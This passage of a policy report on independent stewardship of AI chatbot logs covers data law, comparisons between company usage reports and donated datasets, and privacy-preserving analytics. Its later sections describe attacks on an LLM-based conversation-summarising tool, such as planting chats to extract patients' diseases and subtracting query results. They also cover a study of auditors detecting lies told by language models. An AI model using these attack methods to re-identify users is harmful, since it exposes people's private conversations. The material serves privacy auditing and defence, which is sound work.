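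Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers, according to netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage (Turki, 2026). A pending EU reform, the Digital Omnibus, could make this harder. As first proposed, it would let companies refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A developer might argue that supplying data to an outside audit is such a purpose. Turki also cites a European Trade Union Institute study that found the reform would weaken workers' data rights.

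In the United States, the data rights a person can delegate depend on the state. California lets residents appoint an agent to request a copy of their information, although a company may ask for signed permission and verify the resident's identity. Several other states let an agent opt a person out of data sales or targeted advertising, but this would not give a steward any logs.

### Whether a developer needs fresh consent

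A European developer that collected conversations to run a chatbot cannot use them for an incompatible new purpose without another legal basis. The GDPR already presumes that scientific research is compatible with the original purpose if suitable safeguards are in place. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the main Digital Omnibus text, would state this more plainly. It would also define scientific research, confirm that research is a legitimate interest, and widen the exceptions to the duty to inform people. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines scientific research broadly enough to include commercial work.

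A developer may therefore be able to supply logs for research without asking every user again. But a routine compliance audit or a search for spam accounts may not count as research. Conversations about health, religion, politics or sex also need an additional legal ground, such as explicit consent or a specific research exemption. A developer could cite these uncertainties to refuse a steward, and even one that wanted to help might reasonably worry about them.

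Truly anonymous data, such as suitably large aggregate counts, fall outside the GDPR, but de-identified conversations may still be covered. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, wants to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymised records.

American developers have more freedom. Houser and Bagby list three federal duties that apply to most consumer data: take reasonable measures against breaches, follow the company's own terms and privacy policy, and avoid unfair or deceptive practices. A developer whose privacy policy allows sharing with outside researchers may therefore not need fresh consent. But if the policy promised to keep chats private, quietly changing it to allow sharing of old conversations could lead the Federal Trade Commission to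 take action.

State laws and special rules for health, financial and children's data may impose further limits. The Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, bars some communication services from disclosing the contents of messages without consent, but whether it covers chatbot developers is unsettled.

### Europe's neutral intermediaries and altruism organisations

The Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, created two categories that resemble stewards. One, the data intermediary, connects people or companies that have data with those who want to use it. According to the European Commission's public register, an intermediary may charge for this service but may not sell the data or use them to develop its own products. It must keep the service in a separate legal entity, and its prices cannot depend on whether a customer buys something else. Cooperatives can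 also qualify as intermediaries.

A data altruism organisation collects data that people or companies give for a public purpose, for no payment beyond their costs. It must be non-profit and legally independent of any for-profit entity, according to *Registration of a data altruism organisation in the Austrian register* on Austria's Business Service Portal. For personal data, the people concerned must consent, so a developer could not donate its users' chats on their behalf, although it could donate non-personal data.

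These rules suit a donation archive better than a monitoring body. An intermediary could pass logs to an auditor but could not freely search them for its own investigation. It might need a customer's request even to look for spam accounts split between two companies.

Few organisations have registered. In November 2025, a European Commission staff paper counted 27 intermediaries, although the Commission had expected 100 to 150. By May 2026 the register listed 33 in eight countries, 22 of them in France and the Netherlands. The Commission's equivalent register for data altruism organisations listed only one in March 2025, Datalog, a Barcelona association that works with city data. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), describes Datalog's secure environment, where researchers can analyse real data but cannot take them away. A log steward could use the same method.

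Governments caused some of the delay. In May 2024 the Commission began proceedings against 18 member states that had not notified it of an authority to supervise the scheme, and six still had not done so by November 2025. The rules may also discourage applicants. At a meeting of the EU's data advisory board, half of respondents called the requirement for a separate legal entity especially burdensome, and intermediaries complained that limits on enriching and analysing data made it hard to earn enough to stay in business. For altruistic sharing, respondents to a public consultation named legal and administrative complexity as the largest obstacle, followed by low trust and lack of money.

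### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the Data Governance Act and moving a lighter version of its rules into another law, the Data Act. Intermediaries would no longer have to register, but those that wanted an official label could apply for one and accept conditions in return.

A June 2026 draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), shows how this could work:

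- A registered intermediary could offer extra services, such as analysis, at a customer's explicit request. These would need functional separation from the intermediary service but no separate company, and small firms would be exempt even from that.
- Companies that EU competition rules designate as "gatekeepers" could not offer such extra services as registered intermediaries.
- Altruism organisations would still have to be non-profit and legally independent of for-profit entities.
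- An organisation that kept breaking the rules after a warning would lose its label and its place on the register.

The extra services could help a steward that wants to analyse logs as well as pass them on. But the draft's preamble would exclude a service used only by a closed group of companies that decides who else may join, so AI developers could not get the label for a shared steward if they alone controlled admission.

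A developer could also avoid these neutrality conditions by supporting an unregistered intermediary. *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis*, from the digital-rights network EDRi, warns that the trust label could come to exist in name only. A draft opinion from the European Parliament's legal affairs committee (2026) seeks stronger safeguards for intermediaries' neutrality. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that two other committees want new rules on intermediation.

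As of late 2026, none of this has replaced the Data Governance Act. Member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still need a deal with Parliament. Earlier that month, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that Parliament's camps were still far apart. Neither the current categories nor the proposed ones require an AI developer to give its logs to a steward.

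### Legal forms and the four routes of capture

A steward's constitution can keep a developer off the steward's board, but it cannot make the developer deliver complete records. The table describes each legal form with the strongest terms its founders could adopt.

| Form | Developer chooses the data | Developer shapes the questions | Developer reviews findings | Developer controls money or ownership |
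|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust for beneficiaries | Open without a strong supply contract | Trustees can refuse, if the deed gives the developer no say | Trustees can refuse, unless the supply contract allows review | No shares to buy, but funding can still create dependence |
| Non-charitable purpose trust | Same as above | Protection depends on an independent enforcer | Protection depends on the enforcer and supply contract | No shares to buy; the founder may choose the enforcer |
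| Charitable company | Open without a strong supply contract | Directors must follow the charity's purposes | Directors can refuse, unless the supply contract allows review | Strong protection if developers are not members; funding remains a risk |
| Other non-profit company | Open without a strong supply contract | Depends on who controls the members' votes | Depends on the board and supply contract | Weak if the founder controls the votes |
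| Cooperative | Narrower if members supply their own records, but the developer still designs the download | Members decide | Members decide, unless a contract gives the developer a say | Hard to buy votes, but members may sell access |
| Contract alone | Can require complete delivery and inspection | Can guarantee free choice of questions | Can ban prior approval | Weak when the contract comes up for renewal |
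| Statutory body | Can close this route if the law compels delivery and inspection | Closed to the developer, but open to government | Can publish if the law protects that power | Public funding helps, but government controls the budget |
| EU altruism organisation | Open, unless users donate their own records | Limited to the public purposes that donors accept | The label alone does not prevent review by contract | Must be legally independent of for-profit entities, but may still need their money |

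## What independent datasets show that company reports leave out

A steward is worth the legal trouble only if the figures developers already publish are not enough. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google have released studies of how people use their products. Researchers can now compare those studies with surveys and with chats collected without the companies' help.

### What the four companies publish

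OpenAI's best-known study classified about a million ChatGPT messages from May 2024 to June 2025. According to Sherwood News, the sample excluded minors, people who weren't logged in, and privacy-conscious users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. OpenAI also publishes regularly updated aggregate data called Signals. Its figures on business customers cover only ChatGPT Enterprise. As TechInformed points out, they leave out employees' personal accounts and any tool built on the API, the interface through which other software calls a model.

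Anthropic's January 2026 report covered a million conversations on its consumer service, Claude.ai, and a million API records. Anthropic classed 46% of the consumer conversations as work, according to MINT Research's digest *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026). *Where can AI be used?* (2026) reports that Microsoft's main study used about 200,000 Copilot conversations. Another Microsoft project, *Measuring AI Diffusion*, estimates the share of working-age people who use AI in 148 economies but does not cover what they ask.

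The largest published sample is in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), which covers 14.65 million interactions with the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google Search and the Gemini API over two weeks in April 2026. It excludes Google Workspace, the AI Overviews in search results, and the content of paid API requests. Software summarised each conversation, keeping only what it needed to categorise it, and Google discarded clusters with fewer than 10 users. The final dataset contains no conversation text, so nobody can return to it with a new question, for example about self-harm.

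These omissions can affect the reports' conclusions. Iscenko and colleagues find no evidence in their data that AI is about to displace white-collar workers on a massive scale. But Google could not classify paid API requests, and Anthropic's January report found that automated use dominated its own API traffic. Google acknowledges that its data may under-represent business use.

The companies' estimates of how much use is for work also differ. Google puts it at 14% and Anthropic at 46%, while OpenAI's study implies less than 30%. Programmers may prefer Claude, or the companies may have defined work differently or sampled different products. Outsiders cannot tell from aggregate data which of these explain the difference.

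### The AI Observatory

In August 2026, a team led by Anka Reuel of Stanford and Shayne Longpre, a recent MIT graduate, presented the AI Observatory, a public collection of evidence on chatbot use. Their paper, *The AI Observatory: A Public Measure of Real-World AI Use*, covers 24,521 conversations containing 85,633 turns, each a prompt and its reply. About 5,000 people held these conversations with 52 models between 2023 and 2025.

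The seven source datasets are WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, Chatbot Arena, ShareGPT, AI Archive, a set of shared Grok chats, and the National Internet Observatory. The team labelled the conversations using 145 features, which cover each exchange's purpose, style and topic, the form of the answer, and any sensitive content. Other researchers can search the labels, but the Observatory does not redistribute the raw chats.

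The most useful test concerned Anthropic. Outsiders cannot inspect the conversations that Anthropic leaves out of its work-focused analysis, but they can apply the same method to conversations they already have. When the Observatory team did so, it removed 48% of their collection. MINT Research gives these figures for what the removed chats contained:

| Content | Share of the removed chats | Share in Anthropic's analysis |
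|---|---|---|
| Health and relationships | 44.2% | 31.2% |
| Harassment and hate | 27.5% | 5.66% |
| Sexual content | 16.7% | 2.4% |

If the right-hand column describes the chats that the filter kept, harassment and hate appeared in about 16% of the whole collection, but someone who saw only those the filter kept would put the figure at about a third of that.

The 48% measures the filter's effect on the Observatory's chats, and the effect on Claude's own traffic could be larger or smaller. Anthropic told Eileen Guo, who reported the study for *MIT Technology Review*, that its reports follow its research teams' specific questions. An economist studying work has good reason to drop conversations about a break-up, and the January report counts personal and educational use separately, so the 48% is not evidence of concealment. But figures from a work-focused sample should not be treated as a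 measure of how often people harass others or confide in a chatbot.

Other reports have similar gaps. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of the stories people write with chatbots, notes that recent reports by two companies do not mention erotic or pornographic content. OpenAI does report some personal use, which United Nations University gives as 1.9% of messages for relationships and 0.4% for role-play. The Observatory's figure for relationships also includes health, and it counts conversations rather than messages, so it cannot show that OpenAI's number is wrong.

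The Observatory's comparisons between models are weaker. Coding was more common with Claude, role-play and social conversation with Gemini, homework with ChatGPT, and news, politics and misinformation with Grok. But the seven datasets were collected in different ways, and people may be more likely to publish a political exchange with Grok than a private one. An average of about 470 conversations per model also leaves few examples of uncommon uses.

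Conversations in WildChat grew longer between 2023 and 2025 and contained more small talk. The researchers interpret this as growing companionship use, although a change in who visited WildChat could have produced the same trend. Guo notes that donors may hold back sensitive chats. If they do, the Observatory would also underestimate the material that company reports omit.

### Workers' answers and company logs

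A survey doesn't depend on which chats a company or donor chooses to release. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared survey answers with usage figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. David Deming, a co-author, had also worked on OpenAI's study (Harvard, 2025).

Economists surveyed about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw the ten tasks that a US government database ranks as most important for their occupation, and marked which ones they did and which they used AI for. The economists then calculated how AI use was divided among 332 work activities in the survey and in each company's published data.

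A correlation of 1 means the shares in two sources rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The middle column compares only how the activities rank in each source.

| Sources compared | 332 activities | Ranking of the 332 | Nine broad groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey and OpenAI | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Survey and Anthropic | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Survey and Microsoft | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
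| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

The low numbers in the first column are not evidence that any company falsified its data or that workers answered carelessly. Anthropic's and Microsoft's datasets match each other even less than either matches the survey. A few activities also have a very large effect on the numbers. Editing written material makes up 15.1% of OpenAI's data but 0.1% of the survey's, and this gap accounts for half of the total squared difference between them.

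Much of that gap probably comes from how chats are classified. Suppose an economics professor asks a chatbot to help analyse data for a paper. The government database counts this as part of the professor's task of researching a topic. A classifier with access only to the chat may label it data analysis, which the database does not list as a task for economics professors. Similarly, only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which the database lists editing as a separate task, although far more people edit as part of writing reports or legal documents.

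Even perfect classification would leave a difference, because a log counts chats and the survey counts workers who use AI for a task. Bick and colleagues write a task's share of all chats as

*c* = *ω* × *a* × *n* / *C*,

where *ω* is the task's share of work in the economy, *a* is the share of workers doing it who use AI, *n* is the number of chats that each instance takes, and *C* is a total that makes the shares add up to one. Suppose equal numbers of workers use AI to debug code and to write a letter, but debugging takes ten messages and the letter takes one. Debugging would fill ten times as much of the log. The problem is worst in OpenAI's data, which count single messages, while Anthropic and Microsoft classify whole conversations.

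The survey has weaknesses too. It relies on people's accounts of their own behaviour and misses AI use outside their ten listed tasks. Its sample came from an online panel, although its results closely match official statistics on employment and earnings. The company data also come from different periods, and Anthropic's dates from March 2025.

Company reports and independent datasets cannot replace each other. Economists have used occupational figures derived from Claude chats to estimate which jobs AI will affect, and Bick and colleagues conclude that such figures are likely to be inaccurate. Outsiders with access to full logs could test other classifications, but they still would not learn most users' occupations or anything about people who do not use AI. Google's data were missing from the comparison because Google had not published its results by task.

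### Chats collected without the companies

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, built the WildChat dataset by putting two free chatbots online, one running GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4. In return, users had to agree twice to the collection and publication of their conversations. The original release contains 1,039,785 transcripts from April 2023 to May 1, 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*.

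*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes that WildChat also records location, technical details of each request and a scrambled version of the user's internet address, so researchers can study behaviour over time. Nobody knows the users' ages or occupations. The chatbots were on Hugging Face, a site for people who build or study AI models, so the users were probably more technical than most. They also used a plain research website rather than ChatGPT. *ShareChat* (2025) objects that such websites remove the product features that shape behaviour.

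ShareChat instead collected 142,808 conversations, with more than 660,000 turns, from links that users of five chatbots had made public. These conversations come from the real products, but people mostly share chats they find funny, impressive or alarming. Consent is also less clear than in WildChat, since someone who creates a link for a friend may not expect a researcher to copy the conversation. *sharetrawl*, a later collection that extends ShareChat, held 244,484 conversations from nine services in September 2026 and grows every week. Its maintainers say other public datasets lag current use by 6 to 12 months and often remove toxic replies. Both the delay and the removals would make it harder for an auditor to find failures in a new model.

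Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* has a much larger group of known contributors. The published figures run from July 2025 to June 2026 and cover 65,689 of its 73,852 panel members. Because the researchers know who the members are, they can compare groups, and they found, for example, that mothers ask about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers do. A full year of data also shows seasonal changes, such as questions about schoolwork falling by half over the winter break, that Google's two weeks of data from April could not show.

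Usage figures from the same archive depend heavily on who chooses the categories. Health is the main subject of 10.2% of the conversations, but the share rose to 22% when the researchers counted every conversation with any health content, including emotional support. A developer could make health advice look like a minor or a major use by publishing only one of these figures, without reporting anything false.

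Smaller studies often collect more from each person. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and obtained histories that went back as far as December 2022. Their conversations averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 1.7 in the study's comparison set of 4.7 million conversations. The 300 histories would be more useful for studying harms that develop slowly.

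| Collection | Size | How it obtained the chats | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, original release | 1,039,785 conversations | Free chatbots in exchange for consent | Technical users; demographics unknown |
| *ShareChat* | 142,808 conversations | Links that users had made public | Chats worth showing to others |
| Rutgers University | 3.4 million conversations from 65,689 adults | Opt-in panel | Willing ChatGPT users in the United States |
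| *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* | 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 people | Payment through a data company | Americans willing to sell ChatGPT or Gemini histories |
| *Bowling with ChatGPT* | 138,231 conversations from 300 people | Recruitment through Prolific | Online research participants |

The most intimate chats are the hardest to collect through donation. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, began with 553 donated transcripts from Replika and Character.AI, but only 145 remained after the researchers removed very short conversations and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. The transcripts also lacked the settings that users or companies had given each character, so the researchers could not tell whether a troubling reply came from the underlying model or from instructions to behave that way.

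*AI-Wrapped* (2026), which gave participants a summary of their own chatbot use in return for their records, found that privacy worries and the work of exporting chats made collection difficult. But MFour (2026), a market research company that sells consumer data to brands, announced that its opt-in panel had supplied more than a million ChatGPT conversations in 22 days. A steward could buy such data without asking OpenAI, but would then depend on a company that chooses its panel to suit advertisers.

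### How much data an audit requires

No single number of conversations would be enough for every audit. Goyal and colleagues found that the value of extra data depended on the task, though their experiments did not use real usage logs.

The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. More queries, up to 100 per estimate, reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the neural network acting as auditor was reasonably large. Seeing inside the audited model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a larger sample gives a better estimate of each group's average.

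Their second task was to catch a developer that answered one query with the model's response to another. An auditor that saw only the final prediction did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. When the auditor could see the model's internal calculations, more queries helped, but only up to about 100 per model.

For the third task, the auditor had to detect lies by four large language models. Goyal and colleagues measured how reliably it ranked a lie as more suspicious than an honest reply, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The auditor scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internals. It scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer.

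But the auditor earned these scores on the kinds of lie it had trained on. Even with the most data and full access, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on new kinds of lie, and extra transcripts often made it slightly worse. A steward with millions of similar chats might therefore help an auditor less than one with a smaller but more varied archive. Real logs could supply that variety, but someone would still have to establish which replies were lies.

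### What donated chats can replace

Donated chats can already replace company reports for many questions about what people discuss and how conversations unfold. They are better than a company's logs for comparing services, because one person can donate records from several. Researchers can also ask donors about their jobs, their health or what they did after reading an answer. The Rutgers researchers had 3.4 million conversations, so they could measure uncommon behaviour such as asking ChatGPT for evidence, which users did in 0.22% of political conversations.

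Archives of donated conversations are much less reliable for measuring how common something is among all users. Suppose 2% of conversations concern a subject so sensitive that people are half as likely to donate them. These conversations would make up only about 1% of the archive, and doubling the number of donors would not correct the error. Only the developer has the complete set of conversations needed to calculate the rate.

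Full logs are also necessary for finding very rare failures and coordinated abuse. The Rutgers archive, a year of chats from tens of thousands of people, equals about seven minutes of ChatGPT traffic in mid-2025, so it is unlikely to contain several accounts from the same spam network. Donated collections largely lack chats from children and business customers. The ChatGPT download that *Bowling with ChatGPT* describes doesn't include the developer's risk flags.

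A steward with both kinds of data could use the donated chats to check whether the developer's logs were complete. It could ask for all the logs from a certain week, then search them for donated chats from the same week. If the developer had left out 3% of conversations at random, a random sample of 100 donated chats would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing conversation. The steward would need permission to match the records and would have to allow for chats that users had since deleted. A developer that removed only conversations about suicide would be harder to catch, because the steward would need enough donors who had talked about suicide and were willing to share those chats.

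## Tests of whether aggregate logs protect privacy and stay useful

Researchers can answer questions with full logs that they can't answer with donated chats, but few users would want a steward to give researchers their conversations. The usual compromise is to let software read the conversations and show people only aggregate data. This works only if nobody can trace the aggregate data to a person and the data still contains what an auditor needs.

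### How Anthropic Insights works

Anthropic has the best-documented tool of this kind. It introduced the tool as Clio in 2024 and now calls it Anthropic Insights. The tool works in four steps:

1. A Claude model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user is working on. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other private details.
2. Software turns each open-ended answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers whose numbers are similar. It simply counts the answers to multiple-choice and numerical questions.
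3. The software drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of answers from each remaining group and writes a title and short description. Another model then checks the descriptions for private information.

In one conversation from the public WildChat data, a user asked why their crew in a Roblox game would want to play ranked matches while the top crews were online. An analyst would see only the title and size of the group of conversations it was placed in, "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings". The 2024 paper *Clio* estimated that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

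Anthropic tested the tool on 19,476 invented chats in 15 languages, and it put 94% of them in the correct category out of 20 broad ones. On a second set about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%, partly because Claude was evasive about such material. Staff also checked by hand 5,904 assignments of real conversations to groups and found that about 3% of the conversations did not clearly belong in their group.

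In the privacy test, a language model graded 5,000 conversations at each stage. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the group descriptions. The grader had scored 98% on a test set that Anthropic wrote, but both the grader and the systems that produced the summaries and descriptions were language models.

### Errors that nobody can look up

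The 2024 accuracy figures apply only to conversation topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the paper contains no validation for questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions, which auditors often want answered.

According to the appendix, if a question asks what Claude did badly in each conversation, the model will find a fault in every one, however small, unless it can answer "nothing notable". The instructions for describing groups also slightly favour clear descriptions of harm, so ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic therefore advises researchers not to measure how common a harm is by the size of groups built from open-ended answers. Two runs on the same data will also produce different groups, while multiple-choice questions give steadier counts.

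Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. When it let three outside teams study Claude usage in 2026, the teams first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one question from the University of Oxford's team because it suspected bad wording had distorted them.

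A steward could catch many of these errors by having a few authorised people read a random sample of the raw conversations. If they read 300 and the model had labelled every one correctly, they could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 1%.

### The Imperial College audit

Before Anthropic released the data from the three studies in August 2026, it asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to break its privacy protections. It gave the lab a threat model, a description of what an attacker might want, know and be able to do. Anthropic has since published an updated version of the threat model.

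The threat model lists four harms:

- linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude
- learning a sensitive fact about such a person
- learning something about the members of a small, recognisable group, such as a local congregation
- linking an organisation to a non-public activity, such as an unannounced product

The imagined attacker is based on the "motivated intruder" standard, which Anthropic borrowed from Britain's data protection regulator. The intruder is competent, will search any public source and, in Anthropic's version, can use the most capable AI models. The intruder also knows how the tool works, what the researchers asked, which products they studied and how many conversations they sampled. An attack can succeed without singling anyone out. Narrowing a group to twenty real people might be harmless if they asked about swimming, but not if they asked how to end a relationship.

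The lab had two weeks, the group descriptions that Anthropic was about to publish, and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. It re-identified no users and found no violation of the threat model. However, it linked one group, with high confidence, to a popular open-source project because the description had kept phrases specific to that software. Anthropic did not count this as a violation, since many unrelated people used the project and nothing connected any of them to the group. It still plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and run the lab's method itself on future releases.

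The result is reassuring about these descriptions, but an audit of published outputs cannot test the whole system. Anthropic's staff had already read every description and removed or edited some, so the lab could not tell how much private information the software would have released without this review. A steward that ran hundreds of studies might not be able to review every description by hand. The descriptions will also stay public while AI models improve and other datasets appear, so an attack that failed in 2026 might work later. Nobody could tell from the outputs whether Anthropic had supplied all the relevant conversations.

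### Planted conversations

In its threat model, Anthropic also assumed that attackers would work only from published material. It considered an attacker who plants conversations before a study to expose another user's conversations, but judged this too difficult to be a serious risk.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested such an attack on their own copy of the tool. They mixed invented medical chats with real ones from WildChat and tried to discover each invented patient's disease. Their attacker knew the patient's age, gender and at least one symptom.

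In sets of about 1,000 chats, with one symptom known, the attack confidently extracted the disease from 65% of the target chats when Alibaba's Qwen models ran the tool and from 17% when Claude models did. Almost all of these answers were correct. Larger datasets gave more protection. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the share fell from 26% of targets among 1,000 chats to 2% among 100,000. The model that checks descriptions for private information rejected none of the 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease.

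Anthropic's studies each used a random sample of about 250,000 conversations, so an attacker would also have to get enough planted conversations into the sample. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, getting 50 planted conversations into it takes about 50,000 submissions. Anthropic adds that it publishes the sample's dates only after the study. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and that criminals already submit conversations in bulk. The network of fraudulent accounts described earlier shows that bulk submission is possible.

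The risk to a typical user looks small, but it would grow as a steward admitted more researchers. A simple defence would be to sample only from a period that ended before anyone proposed the study, so that nobody could plant conversations in the sample. The developer would have to keep its logs long enough to allow this.

### Recovering a hidden count

A table of accurate counts can reveal a number its publisher meant to hide. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% showed "low" frustration and 29% "medium". The table omits "high" because too few users fall into it, but 100 − 70 − 29 = 1, so exactly one conversation was "high".

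Anthropic does not count this as a harm unless it helps someone learn about an identifiable person. That could happen if the group concerned an unusual illness and a reader knew one of the patients. Hiding "medium" as well would solve the problem, since the reader would know only that the two categories total 30, but researchers would lose a useful figure. Rounding helps in larger groups. If the same rounded percentages described 10,000 conversations, the hidden number could be anything from 0 to about 200.

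Subtracting one query's answer from another's can also reveal information about one person. Suppose a system answers only about groups of at least 100 people. Someone asks how many of a company's 140 employees discussed debt, then asks the same about the 139 other than the finance director. Both groups meet the minimum, but answers of 12 and 11 would reveal that the finance director discussed debt.

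Anthropic reduces this risk by drawing a new random sample for each study, and says it would reconsider if it ran several studies on one sample or followed users over time. A steward would need stronger protection against it if it allowed the long-term tracking that the Center for Humane Technology wants.

### Differential privacy in numbers

Differential privacy is such a defence. It adds calibrated random noise to results so that one person's data can change them only slightly. Take two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that differ by one record. A method *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *E*,

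Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *E*] + *δ*.

*ε* is the privacy budget, and *δ* is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. If *δ* is zero and *ε* is 0.1, including someone's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely. If *ε* is 10, it could make a result up to about 22,000 times as likely, so the guarantee offers little protection.

If each user has only one conversation, nobody can change a count by more than one. A standard method is then to add random noise to each count, drawn from a Laplace distribution centred on zero. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/*ε*, or about 14 for a privacy budget (*ε*) of 0.1.

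Each new answer about the same people reveals a little more, so queries must share the budget. If 100 queries split a budget of 1 equally, each gets 0.01, and the standard deviation rises to about 141. The table shows the range in which 95% of published figures would fall.

| True count | One query with a budget of 0.1 | 100 queries sharing a budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 to 70 | −260 to 340 |
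| 40,000 | 39,970 to 40,030 | 39,700 to 40,300 |

The noise makes almost no difference to a count of 40,000. But suppose a chatbot told 40 people to stop taking their medication. With one query, a steward could see that something was probably wrong but not how many people it affected. With 100 queries, the steward could not tell 40 from zero.

Some sets of queries cause less privacy loss than others. If each conversation belongs to only one of 100 topics, a steward can publish all 100 counts with the same privacy loss as publishing one. When queries overlap, better methods of calculating the total privacy loss can also reduce the noise needed.

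Hiding heavy users takes more noise. If one person can contribute up to 50 conversations to a count, the noise must be 50 times as large as it would be if each person contributed only one. Even for a single query with a privacy budget of 0.1, its standard deviation would be about 707. Hiding only one conversation at a time takes less noise but gives less protection. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that someone with several conversations can affect both how a tool forms its groups and several of the statistics it publishes.

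### Private versions of the grouping tools

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a differentially private tool, built at Google, that is similar to Clio. The tool adds noise when it groups conversations, counts the members of each group and chooses keywords for them. The model that writes the final descriptions receives only the keywords.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a public collection of chats and measured how many topics from a non-private version survived. As they cut the budget for forming groups from 10 to 2 and the budget for keywords from 5 to 1, topic coverage fell from 0.72 to 0.08 and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Cutting the grouping budget from 10 to 8 removed only 11% of the groups but 36% of the topic coverage, and they could not tell which topics were lost.

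The descriptions also became vaguer. A conversation in which someone asked whether the assistant spoke Russian was grouped under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". An AI judge still preferred the private descriptions in 62% to 70% of comparisons, so a steward should not rely on such a judge to decide whether its data remain useful.

Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on a version of Urania. With Claude models and a very loose privacy budget of 25, the attacker's confident answers were correct 48% of the time, down from 100%. With Qwen models and a budget of 50, they were all still correct. Noise can therefore stop an attack that an AI privacy checker misses, but a system can meet the formal definition of differential privacy and still leak private information.

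Google has since improved the technique. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) replaces numerical grouping with a language model that proposes topics from noisy keyword counts and then sorts the documents into them. It performed much better than Urania at the tightest of three privacy budgets (0.1, 1 and 10), although the test data were texts such as banking queries and film reviews rather than chatbot logs. Running it on the largest dataset cost about $175, compared with $40 for Urania.

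If the noise hides all the keywords, Calliope's model generates topics from its general knowledge. The list may look sensible, but it shows what people would be likely to discuss rather than what they did discuss, so it could easily mislead an auditor looking for something unexpected. Like Urania, Calliope protects each document separately, not everything one person wrote.

In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (November 2026) used Urania to analyse 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making or editing images. They set a strict total privacy budget of at most 0.04 and dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations, but could still describe about 800 groups and compare them on 21 features, such as whether users asked to change a background.

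But the study was about popular uses. It left out conversations that fitted none of its categories, and in the social category it kept only groups that matched trends already known from the press, social media and blogs. The study is good evidence that a company can describe common behaviour with strong privacy, but it could not have found a new kind of abuse.

### Clean rooms and secure hardware

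A clean room hides the raw text and can also block the release of results that break set rules, such as the 100-user minimum in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use.

A minimum group size of 100 is easy to understand and leaves large counts exact, but does not stop someone from subtracting one answer from another. Annamalai and colleagues add that an attacker could use fake accounts to bring a small group up to 100. They consider OpenAI's method safer than Clio in one respect, because OpenAI's classifiers choose from fixed labels instead of writing free descriptions that might repeat a secret. But fixed labels cannot reveal a problem that nobody thought to include.

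Whoever runs a clean room can usually still see the data. Secure hardware can remove that need for trust. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe one that Google already uses:

1. A phone encrypts a record and attaches a list of the programs that may process it, with their privacy settings.
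2. A key service, which also runs on secure hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs.
3. A language model classifies the record inside the protected area. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* gives "is the user frustrated?" as an example of a question it could answer.
4. The system combines the answers, adds noise and releases only the totals.

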